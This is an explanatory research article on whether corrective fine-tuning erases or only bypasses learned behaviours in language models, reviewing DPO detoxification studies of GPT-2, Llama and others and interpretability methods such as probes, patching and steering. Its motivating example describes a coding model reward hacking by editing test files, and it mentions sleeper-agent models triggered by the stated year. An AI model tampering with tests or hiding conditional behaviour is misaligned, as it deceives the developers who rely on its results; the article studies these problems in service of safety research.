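# Does corrective fine-tuning erase learned behaviors or bypass them? Mechanistic evidence and what it means for reward hacking

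## What erasing a behavior would mean, and how researchers look for it

Corrective fine-tuning is further training meant to stop a language model from doing something it already does. Language models first learn from enormous amounts of text (pretraining) and then go through rounds of fine-tuning, shorter training on narrower data that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a coding tool. Unwanted behaviors can arise at any stage. Developers usually respond with another round of fine-tuning, which continues until the behavior no longer shows up in tests. Researchers have begun using experiments to determine whether this removes whatever produced the behavior inside the model, or leaves it in place and works around it.

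Suppose a coding model is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and gets a reward when a set of automated tests passes. Eventually the model starts editing the test file, which earns the same reward as fixing the program. Scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The developer notices, collects solutions that fix the program without changing the tests, and trains the model on them until it stops editing the tests, and its tampering rate on new tasks is now zero.

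Very different models could produce that zero. In one, the mechanism that led from "these tests are hard to pass" to "edit the tests" no longer exists. In another, the mechanism is intact, but ordinary coding prompts no longer trigger it. A third still tampers whenever a task looks unlike the ones in the correction data. The developer can't find out which one they have by running more tests of the same sort, and the difference matters as soon as somebody fine-tunes the model again or puts it to a new use. Reward hacking is still a problem, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a 2026 assessment of security incidents that reducing it in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance".

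### How developers train a behavior away

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. The developer supplies tasks with honest solutions, and each training step makes the next word of the solution a little more probable. Nothing in the data shows tampering or marks it as wrong. Tampering becomes rarer only because making the honest continuation more probable leaves less probability for tampering.

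Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same task, one preferred (such as an honest fix) and one rejected (such as an edited test file). Training widens the gap in probability between the two, relative to the same gap in a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before the correction. Once the model favors the honest answer by clearly more than the reference model does, the pair has little further effect.

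GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less probable. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sample four answers per prompt to correct a cheating model in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model's outputs from drifting far from those of a reference model. Unlike SFT, GRPO acts on the model's own mistakes, but only those that appear in the sample. If all four answers get the same score, the group provides no signal about which answers to make more probable. GRPO can also cause reward hacking, because when the grader is a test suite, an answer that edits the test file can score above average.

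### Weights, activations and the room for a detour

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes it as a shared channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

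Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, for example from a function's name to the place where the program calls it. The MLP works on each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the stream with its own pattern and, if the match is strong enough, becomes active and adds a second pattern to the stream.

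Those patterns consist of weights, which change during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The numbers in the stream are activations, which are computed anew for each prompt. Suppose one neuron pushes the model toward editing tests when active. Training can stop the push by rewriting the neuron's weights, or it can leave the neuron alone and slightly adjust earlier layers so that the stream no longer matches the neuron's pattern. The model's outward behavior looks the same either way. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a small artificial network, reports that useful information about a suppressed output could remain just below a neuron's activation threshold, and that restoring a single number, the neuron's bias, partly exposed it. The same repair failed when the network had also been free to adapt its internal representation, and the paper does not claim that large language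 models behave this way.

### Four things the training might have done

*Erasure* means that the computation that produced the behavior is gone or overwritten, so no input and no small internal change restores the behavior. *Bypass* means that the computation is still in the weights but the model's activations no longer trigger it. Researchers reported this pattern in GPT-2 after training against toxic text. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes deletion in image classifiers, which removes a class of images from the representations in all layers, from suppression, which leaves the class there and masks it at the output.

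A *wrapper* is a small, localized transformation that the model learns on top of an existing capability and that changes its output. The term comes from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). In their simplest example, a model that can already count one letter has to count a second, which always appears a fixed number more times than the first in the training data. The model can keep counting the first letter and add the difference. Jain and colleagues also consider two other possibilities, that fine-tuning deletes the old capability or that it amplifies a different one until it outweighs the old one. In a model that has learned to tamper, the ability to solve tasks honestly might well outweigh the tampering in this way.

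*Conditional suppression* means the behavior stops in the contexts the correction covered but continues in others. Researchers showed that models can behave conditionally like this by building "sleeper agents", which act normally or dangerously depending on the year stated in the prompt.

Researchers would expect different results under each outcome. In the table, a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property in a model's activations. Here, they use probes to detect products of the old computation, such as a plan to edit the tests. A causal intervention changes activations or weights directly to see whether the output changes too.

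| Outcome | Weights | Probe accuracy | Causal intervention | Contexts outside the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The weights behind the old computation have changed | Falls to the level of a model that never learned the behavior | No small change restores the behavior | The behavior is absent there too |
| Bypass | Those weights are nearly the same; small changes sit elsewhere | Stays high up to the point of the detour | Returning the activations to their old range restores the behavior | The behavior returns on inputs that happen to trigger the old computation |
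| Wrapper | The changes that matter sit in a few neurons or layers | Stays high in the layers before the wrapper | Removing the wrapper restores the old output | The old output returns wherever the wrapper fails to act |
| Conditional suppression | The old weights are nearly the same, with some added dependence on context | Stays high, at least in uncovered contexts | Copying activations from an uncovered context into a covered one restores the behavior | The behavior continues |

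The rows overlap. A wrapper that applies only to familiar prompts is also conditional suppression, and a bypass that an odd prompt can undo is close to it. The weights column gives the weakest evidence of the four, because even a tiny change in the right place can disable a computation. A large change may leave the computation working because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an algorithm can persist in a model while the components that carry it out change.

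Whether a behavior appears erased also depends on when researchers look. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then ran SFT on sequences that used only some of its rules (half of them in the main experiment). The models soon almost stopped producing the other rules, but their internal handling of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, replacing a kept rule in the context with a deleted one of the same meaning barely changed the activations. The internal handling decayed much later, apparently through noise. The time until the behavior stopped was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of the training steps), while the time until the representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square, as would happen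 if random jitter accumulated in the weights. A penalty that tied the weights to their pretrained values could delay or prevent the decay. A transformer trained on English and French, and then only on English, also lost its French output well before its representations of French.

So at least for SFT, bypass may come early in training and erasure late. Corrective training tends to be short and to use small learning rates, which favors bypass. But Luo and colleagues only left rules out of the data. They did not explicitly penalize using the rules or test reinforcement learning.

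### Concept, capability and disposition

Even if the correction worked perfectly, the coding model would probably still contain a lot of information about tampering.

After corrective fine-tuning, a model may keep the *concept*, so that it can still recognize an edit to a test file as cheating. It may also keep the *capability* to make that edit if someone asked. It may or may not keep the *disposition*, which is the tendency to tamper when a task invites it. Researchers who measure AI behavior already distinguish capability from disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the distinction as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is able to assign staff to tasks well but assigns them badly because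 of a gender or age bias, which more skill wouldn't fix.

A developer has good reasons to leave the model's concept of tampering intact. A model that cannot recognize tampering cannot flag it in someone else's code or notice when its own draft is heading toward it. Some evidence also suggests that a clear concept makes a behavior easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on different proportions of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more separately from other concepts. Their raw output was more toxic, but techniques for removing toxicity then achieved a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. The same may not hold for reward hacking in a large coding model, but the result is a reason not to treat every trace of a bad behavior as a defect.

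Tampering with tests requires the ability to edit files and an understanding of how tests run. Honest programming requires the same skills, so erasing them would make the model useless for its job.

The remaining part is the disposition, whatever leads a model to tamper with a test once it recognizes the opportunity. This is what a developer would want to erase, though it may not be a separate mechanism. Many experiments provide the least evidence about it. For instance, Jain and colleagues count a capability as present when a simple linear readout at some layer gives its result. That criterion is sensible for counting letters, but a model could meet it for test tampering without any tendency to tamper.

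### The tools, and how each can mislead

Linear probes take the least compute of these tools and are the easiest to over-interpret. A researcher collects activations from transcripts with and without tampering, fits a weighted sum that separates them, and checks how well it sorts new cases. High accuracy means that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on the last layer still identified the right one 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance.

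The main risk in probing the corrected coding model is mistaking a surviving concept of cheating for a surviving disposition to cheat. If a probe for "this edit would be a cheat" works equally well before and after the correction, the result fits a bypass, a wrapper or conditional suppression, but it fits equally well with a model that has lost the disposition and kept the concept. Low accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect, and a more powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Researchers can guard against some of these problems by training the same probe on random labels for comparison, or by deleting the probe's direction from the residual stream to see whether behavior changes. If behavior doesn't change, the model may still hold a second copy of the information.

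In pruning, researchers remove weights or neurons and test what the model does without them. Jain and colleagues searched fine-tuned models for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. If removing a handful brings the old behavior back, the natural explanation is that fine-tuning had added a wrapper. But the search selects for this result, and with enough freedom it might find a set of neurons whose removal produces the behavior even in a model that never had it. According to Barez and colleagues, the results can also depend on chance and on settings like the learning rate.

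Activation patching copies activations from one run, or one model, into another. A researcher can give the same task to the original model, which tampers, and to the corrected model, then paste the original's activations at one layer into the corrected model. If the tampering resumes, the corrected model's later layers can still carry it out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice of measure and of replacement activations can change the interpretation of the results. It also gives tentative evidence that some replacements put the model in states outside its normal range.

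Patching can miss a real mechanism or suggest a false one. When a researcher knocks out a component, a normally dormant backup may take over and make the component look unimportant, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) recounts from earlier work. The paper itself shows the opposite problem, an illusion that arises when researchers patch one chosen direction instead of the full activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that the patch can switch on a dormant pathway and so cause an effect that the network does not otherwise produce. In one case, patching the chosen direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer gave −8 percent on the same measure.

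The illusion is a particular problem here because a bypass would also leave a dormant pathway behind. If activating that pathway produces tampering, then in the strict sense the behavior is not gone. But the pathway may have existed before the model learned to tamper. To rule that out, researchers have to try the same patch on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the hacking began.

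Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers often get the direction by averaging activations over examples with the behavior and subtracting the average over examples without it. A direction that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another, and since it can affect several things in the model at once, successful steering is weak evidence of how the model normally produces the behavior. A strong enough intervention can also create the behavior it was meant to detect. Jang and colleagues took image classifiers that had "unlearned" a class, restored selected features of that class from the original model, amplified tenfold, and measured whether recognition came back. For most unlearning methods it did. They also tested bird recognition in a model that had been retrained from its pretrained checkpoint without any birds, and accuracy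 rose from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining had survived, which is plausible. If so, the test detects the concept of a bird regardless of its source, and cannot show that anything remains from the training that was supposed to be unlearned.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split activations into many components, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Many latents have a meaning that people can name, so a researcher can look for one that activates on test tampering and track it through the correction. But two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their latents, according to Barez and colleagues. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a feature, and current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. If a tampering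 latent stops activating after correction, the feature may therefore have moved to a different direction rather than been erased.

A cruder test is to train the behavior back in and measure how quickly it returns. In the bilingual experiment of Luo and colleagues, French returned at once if its representations were intact, but much more slowly after they had decayed. Jain and colleagues compare this relearning speed with how quickly a model that never had the capability learns it. For reward hacking, that baseline is too easy to beat, because a model that still knows what tampering is and how to do it should relearn the habit quickly even if the correction erased it completely. The fairer comparison is with a model that has the same knowledge and skill but has never tampered habitually.

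## Preference training against toxic text

GPT-2 medium is a language model with 355 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It learned from web pages, and it continues some prompts with insults or obscenities. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, located weights in GPT-2 that promote such text, trained the model against it with DPO, and then checked what had happened to those weights. They concluded that the model had kept the capability and learned to bypass it. The model is small and old, but their claim about the mechanism was specific enough for other researchers to test.

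### How an MLP layer promotes a toxic word

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and the MLP in each layer has 4,096 neurons. Its residual stream is a vector x of 1,024 numbers. The pattern that a neuron compares with the stream is its key vector k, and the pattern that it adds is its value vector v. Leaving out bias terms, Lee and colleagues write the whole MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = GELU(k₁ · x) v₁ + GELU(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + GELU(k₄₀₉₆ · x) v₄₀₉₆

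The dot product k · x measures how well the stream matches the key. GELU, the model's activation function, leaves large positive matches almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers near zero. The result is the neuron's activation, m, and the layer adds m times the value vector to the stream.

A value vector's effect on words doesn't depend on the prompt. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector e, and adding m v to the stream multiplies that token's probability by exp(m e · v), before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If e · v is 0.5 and the activation m is 2, the factor is about 2.7. A researcher can therefore rank the vocabulary by e · v to see which words a neuron promotes without running the model.

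GPT-2 medium has 98,304 of these neurons. To find the toxic ones, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe took the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens, and classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a vector of 1,024 numbers that points in the direction of toxicity. The researchers compared this vector with every value vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, and kept the 128 closest. One of them, in layer 19, promotes mostly obscenities, and another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

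They then checked that these directions affect what the model writes. They used 1,199 prompts chosen because they lead language models to write extremely toxic text, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. GPT-2's average score was 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the probe vector from the last layer while the model wrote lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting the layer-19 value vector lowered it to 0.305. So the directions promote toxic text. But subtracting a vector from the stream at every token is a much bigger intervention than switching off the neuron it came from, and the result doesn't measure how much of GPT-2's toxicity passes through that neuron.

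### The training

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 DPO pairs using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred answer was GPT-2's most likely continuation. To get the rejected answer, they ran GPT-2 again while pushing its activations toward what their toxicity probe would classify as toxic.

The loss for one pair, with prompt w, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, is

L = −log sigmoid( β log [p(y⁺ | w) / r(y⁺ | w)] − β log [p(y⁻ | w) / r(y⁻ | w)] )

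Here p is the probability under the model in training, and r is the probability under the frozen reference model. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the first ratio and lowering the second.

The constant β sets how far the model has to move before a pair has little effect on training, and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1. A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the sigmoid, which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when the difference between the two log ratios reaches about 22. Because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, small changes to every token can add up to enough to satisfy this loss. If both answers are 64 tokens long and the change is spread evenly, each token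 of the clean answer has to become only 19 percent more probable and each token of the toxic one 16 percent less probable.

Training converged after about 6,000 pairs in the first version of the paper and about 6,700 in the final one. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3, and a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text barely changed.

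In all three examples that Lee and colleagues print, an obscenity ranked lower after training but was still among the five most likely next words. For the prompt "Holy", it fell from first place to fourth, and "cow" became the most likely word.

Preference training hardly changed the weights. Every group of parameters, including the toxic key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart from before training. But on the same 1,199 prompts, the toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues examined were clearly less active than before. Since the neurons' keys were practically the same, the difference had to come from their input, the residual stream.

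### The learned offset

Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts through both models and subtracted one residual stream from the other just before the MLP of layer 19. The difference pointed in much the same direction across prompts. They call this difference an offset and picture it as moving the stream out of the region where the stream matches the toxic keys.

They then looked for the source of the offset in the earlier layers. Oddly, most of the value vectors in the layers before layer 19 had shifted opposite to the offset.

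The explanation is in the activation function. GELU of a strongly negative number is close to zero but still slightly negative. For a neuron whose match with the stream is −2, GELU(−2) is about −0.05. Now let u be a vector of length one in the direction of the offset, and suppose that training changes this neuron's value vector by −0.001 u, which is the "wrong" way. The layer multiplies the value vector by −0.05, so what reaches the stream is

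(−0.05) × (−0.001 u) = +0.00005 u

The sign has flipped, and the tiny change now pushes in the right direction. One neuron like this makes no difference. But there are 77,824 neurons in the layers before layer 19, and most of them are inactive at any moment. If 60,000 of them change in this way, together they add 3 u to the stream. If the toxic key has a dot product of −0.5 with u, its match with the stream falls by 1.5. A match of 1, which gave an activation of 0.84, becomes a match of −0.5, and the neuron is off. (The sizes here are made up, but the arithmetic is what Lee and colleagues describe.)

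The backward shift is also expected from calculus. The gradient for a value vector is the gradient for the stream multiplied by the neuron's activation. If the activation is negative, gradient descent moves the value vector backwards, and the same negative activation reverses the change when the model runs. The optimizer probably helped spread the changes. Lee and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so a barely active neuron's value vector can move almost as far in each step as a very active one's.

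A neuron that is inactive on nearly every prompt makes nearly the same contribution each time. Thousands of these neurons together act like a constant added to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues ask whether training only the model's bias terms, which are also added constants, could have the same effect, but they leave the question for future work.

The paper's final version adds a second model, Llama2-7b, in which DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. The toxic vectors again stayed in place and became less active, but the backward shift through inactive neurons in earlier layers was missing. In Llama2, each neuron's activation is multiplied by a gate that can block it, and both the activation and the gate were lower for the toxic neurons after DPO.

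### Why the changes are so thin

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, favors many tiny changes over a few large ones because tiny changes disturb the rest of the model's behavior less. They contrast their result with that of Jain and colleagues, whose fine-tuning had no such penalty and produced wrappers in late layers.

Lee and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. The loss above has no separate KL term. The pull toward the reference model enters only through β and the two ratios, and they report just one value of β. The conjecture is also incomplete because a KL penalty constrains a model's outputs, not its weights, so a large local weight change that left outputs on ordinary text unchanged would incur very little penalty. Short training with small steps could explain the small changes just as well. The learning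 rate was one millionth, and training took fewer than 2,000 steps with four pairs per step. Luo and colleagues' transformers also kept their old mechanisms through the early part of fine-tuning.

Training a model to avoid toxic text can change its activations in different ways, depending on the method. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares REPO, which is meant to erase toxic representations, with DPO and a related method called NPO. DPO and NPO made small changes to activations across many tokens and layers, while REPO's changes were concentrated in the deeper layers and almost entirely at the toxic tokens.

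### Restoration or amplification?

To show that the DPO-trained model still had the toxic capability, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, almost exactly the 0.453 measured before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse.

Multiplying the keys by ten mainly makes the toxic neurons far more active wherever they were already a little active. Lee and colleagues say that larger keys enlarge the regions of the stream that trigger these neurons. But they define a neuron's region as the set of streams for which GELU(k · x) is above zero, and multiplying k by ten doesn't change that set. A match of −0.2 becomes −2, and the neuron stays off. The bias terms that the formula leaves out could move the boundary somewhat. For a neuron that is already slightly active, suppose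 a match of 1 before DPO gave an activation of 0.84, and the offset reduced the match to 0.3 and the activation to 0.19. With the larger key, the match and the activation are both about 3, so the activation is more than three times what it was before DPO.

So the experiment may have amplified seven toxic neurons instead of undoing the correction. The paper doesn't test the effect of scaling the same seven keys in the untouched GPT-2, and without that control we can't tell reactivation from amplification. If toxicity there had stayed near 0.453, the scaling would look like a repair that only matters once DPO has suppressed these neurons. If it had jumped to, say, 0.7, the scaling would make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, and the match between 0.458 and 0.453 would be a coincidence resulting from the choice of seven neurons and a factor of ten. A cleaner test would return the seven activations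 to their old values, or subtract the measured offset from the residual stream.

Lee and colleagues only partly restored toxicity in Llama2. Forcing eight gates open raised it from 0.138 to 0.217, about a third of the way back to 0.359. Tripling the other factor raised it to 0.244, about halfway. The final version of the paper doesn't report the effect of either change on the untouched Llama2.

### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

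If DPO works by steering the stream away from a few toxic neurons, then turning down those neurons by hand should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, is a coauthor. They used the same 24,576 pairs to train GPT-2 medium and three newer models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They measured toxicity with a different detector, so GPT-2 starts at 0.545 here instead of 0.453.

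They mainly used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in the model from before DPO to their average activations after DPO and measuring how far toxicity fell. Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe achieved 23.9 percent of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16.5 percent in Mistral, 3.1 percent in Llama and 2.5 percent in Gemma. A stricter definition, which counted only neurons whose ten most promoted words included a toxic one, left 59 neurons in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models. Patching these achieved 19.7 percent of the reduction in GPT-2 and less than 2 percent in the others.

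The exact share depends on the method. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, reports 31.8 percent, based on disabling the most toxic neurons. Another, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, reports 4.9 percent, based on adding up how far each neuron's output points along the probe. All of these estimates are well under half.

If the dampening of toxic neurons accounts for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2, undoing it should restore roughly a quarter of the lost toxicity. Lee and colleagues restored all of it by scaling seven keys tenfold. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different training runs and detectors, and because neurons can interact. But it suggests that the scaling did considerably more than reverse DPO's effect on those neurons.

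### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues looked for the rest of the effect in all the other neurons. The value vectors had again barely changed, but there were small changes in activation throughout, with averages ranging from 0.66 percent in Llama to 16.7 percent in Mistral. They calculated how far each neuron's output, m v, pointed along the toxicity probe before and after DPO. This toxic contribution fell in 52 to 58 percent of neurons, depending on the model, and rose in the rest, so DPO's benefit is the net effect of many changes that largely cancel out.

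They sorted the neurons whose toxic contribution decreased into four groups, each labeled with two letters. The first letter is T (toxic) if the neuron's value vector points along the probe and A (anti-toxic) if it points against it. The second is P or N, for a positive or negative activation before DPO.

| Group | Value vector | Activation before DPO | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Toward toxicity | Positive | Activation falls, so the neuron adds less toxicity |
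| TN | Toward toxicity | Negative | Activation becomes more negative, so the neuron subtracts more toxicity |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises, so the neuron subtracts more toxicity |
| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation rises toward zero, so the neuron adds less toxicity |

The AN group is the least intuitive. If a neuron's value vector has a component of −0.5 along the probe and its activation is −0.05, the neuron adds 0.025 in the toxic direction, because the product of two negatives is positive. If DPO moves the activation to −0.02, the neuron adds only 0.01. In GPT-2, where 87 percent of neurons have a negative average activation, AN makes up half of the neurons whose toxic contribution fell, and TP makes up 7 percent. In the newer models, where positive and negative activations are about equally common, each group accounts for 20 to 30 percent. Lee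 and colleagues had considered only TP.

Patching the groups in one after another gave these toxicity scores:

| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
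| Patch TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Patch TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Patch all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Patching all four groups made GPT-2 and Mistral less toxic than DPO did. In Llama it achieved about 85 percent of DPO's reduction, and in Gemma about 94 percent. The effects of the steps don't simply add up, since patching the entire TP group in Mistral reduced toxicity less than patching the 256 most toxic neurons.

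The pattern in the first table follows from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons, so it does not show that DPO organizes a model's neurons into four cooperating groups. They kept only neurons whose toxic contribution fell. Since the value vectors hardly changed, a neuron that points toward toxicity could qualify only if its activation went down, and one that points away only if its activation went up. The selection also explains how a patch can beat DPO. As Yang and colleagues point out, the patch copies the changes that reduce toxicity and skips those that increase it. Across all neurons, they found no meaningful correlation between how toxic a neuron is and how its activation shifted, and they call the shifts "largely random".

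The patching does show that thousands of small changes, most of them in neurons with no obvious link to toxicity, are enough to produce most or all of the reduction. I'd also want to see results from a control that patches the same neurons to their average activations from before DPO. Fixing more than half of a model's MLP neurons at an average also removes their variation from prompt to prompt, and that alone might change how toxic the text is.

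In a further experiment that avoids both problems, Yang and colleagues sorted neurons using only the probe and the activations from before DPO. They then changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, in the direction that lowers toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in every model. The models' Wikipedia continuations matched the real text somewhat less well than before. This is good evidence that very small changes across enough neurons can make a large difference to what a model writes.

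These analyses treat toxicity as a single direction, which is a simplification. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions (roughly strong obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms), about three quarters of the value vectors pointed toward toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another, so the division into four groups no longer held. Lee and colleagues also used the probe to generate the rejected answers, which means DPO trained the models against text that the probe would flag. It isn't surprising, then, that the probe's direction matters.

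### What is left of the bypass

The claim that DPO leaves the toxic weights in place is well supported. Lee and colleagues found this in two models and Yang and colleagues in four, and it is consistent with the obscenities that stay near the top of GPT-2's ranking. But the claim that DPO works by routing the stream around a few toxic neurons has not held up, because the drop in those neurons' activity accounts for only a minor part of the effect, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma.

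That leaves very small changes throughout the network that together counteract toxicity. They are not a wrapper, since there is no small set of neurons to remove. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), which accepts the bypass reading, also treats toxicity as spread across layers. It adopted a multi-layer training objective after an existing unlearning technique gave poor results.

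Yang and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" after DPO, and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. The inference is reasonable, but they did not test it by trying to reverse the correction in a model trained with DPO. Their experiments only reproduce the correction in models without that training. A correction with thousands of parts might just as well be robust to small disruptions, because losing a few parts would hardly matter.

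GPT-2's toxicity also came from pretraining, and it shows mostly in the choice of single words. A habit learned in later training may respond differently to DPO, which in one experiment failed to remove a cheating habit that researchers had trained into a model.

### DPO as a push in one direction

Thousands of tiny changes in neurons can still add up to a simple change in the residual stream. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO amounts to steering with roughly the same vector for every prompt.

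Their argument starts from the last step of the model's computation. If h is the final state of the stream, and e⁺ and e⁻ are the vectors of a preferred and a rejected next token, then

log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) = h · (e⁺ − e⁻)

For a single pair of tokens, the quickest way to widen the gap is to push h along e⁺ − e⁻. But each pair has its own difference vector, and nothing in the formula requires these vectors to point in the same direction. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points this out, and adds that for longer answers the identity holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first diverge. Whether DPO produces a common direction therefore has to be measured.

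Raina and colleagues measured how DPO changed the final state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained on two general collections of human preferences. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the final state before DPO from the final state after it, then averaged these shifts into one vector. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity with the average between 0.92 and 0.96. At a similarity of 0.94, the common direction accounts for about 88 percent of a shift's squared length, but the part specific to the prompt is still about a third as long as the whole shift.

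They also ran the test that Lee and colleagues had not, subtracting the average shift from the trained model's final states. The model's scores on several measures of alignment dropped steadily as they subtracted more, and at about the full length of the vector, the model behaved much as it had before DPO. They don't report what happens when they subtract an unrelated vector of the same length.

This is a better reversal than multiplying keys by ten because the size of the intervention comes from the change that DPO made. However, everything a model does differently has to show up in its final state, so if the difference is nearly the same for every prompt, subtracting it will nearly restore the old outputs, no matter what happened in earlier layers. For example, if DPO had erased a computation that added a constant push toward bad answers, subtracting the vector would put the push back.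 The result does support the conclusion that the prompt-specific content of the final state, such as the answer's topic and which words would fit, largely survived training.

Raina and colleagues go further and conclude that DPO teaches a model behavior rather than beliefs. They measured outputs and activations but had no separate measure of belief to test this conclusion against.

A nearly constant push would help explain why the correction in GPT-2 carried over so well to new prompts. Lee and colleagues trained the model on continuations of Wikipedia sentences, yet toxicity fell by more than half on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Suppression that depended on the style of the training prompts would have had little effect on those prompts. But a constant push also has a fixed size, so a prompt that favors toxic text strongly enough can outweigh it. This may be one reason the toxicity score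 stopped at 0.208 instead of falling to zero.

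## Small models whose programs are known

Nobody has a full description of how GPT-2 produces an insult, so Lee and colleagues had to infer what DPO had left intact. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning small models whose original abilities they had chosen. Some had a program written directly into their weights, and others learned simple tasks from generated strings. Fine-tuning usually left the original ability in place and added a small transformation on top of it. The exceptions depended on the learning rate and on whether the training data contained a shortcut.

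### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide each input x into a part that identifies the task and a part d that contains the data. In "count a: c a b b a b", the words "count a" identify the task and the letters are the data. A capability is a function f from data to answers, such as the number of a's in a string. A model M possesses the capability if, for every input that asks for this task, a linear readout at some layer l gives the right answer:

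Readₗ(M(x)) = f(d)

Because the readout can come from any layer, a model can have a capability that never shows in its output. The definition also applies only to a limited set of inputs. Jain and colleagues compare this to an 8-bit adder, which can add, but only numbers that fit into 8 bits.

Fine-tuning can turn an old capability f into a new function g(f(d)), where g changes the old answer. When g(f(d)) is correct on every example in the fine-tuning data, the old capability is *strongly relevant* to the new task if g(f(d)) is also correct on every other input the task might include, and only *weakly relevant* if it fails on some of them. If the task is to continue film reviews in the same tone, recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting words like "not" is weakly relevant, because such words are common in bad reviews but also appear in praise such as "definitely not bad".

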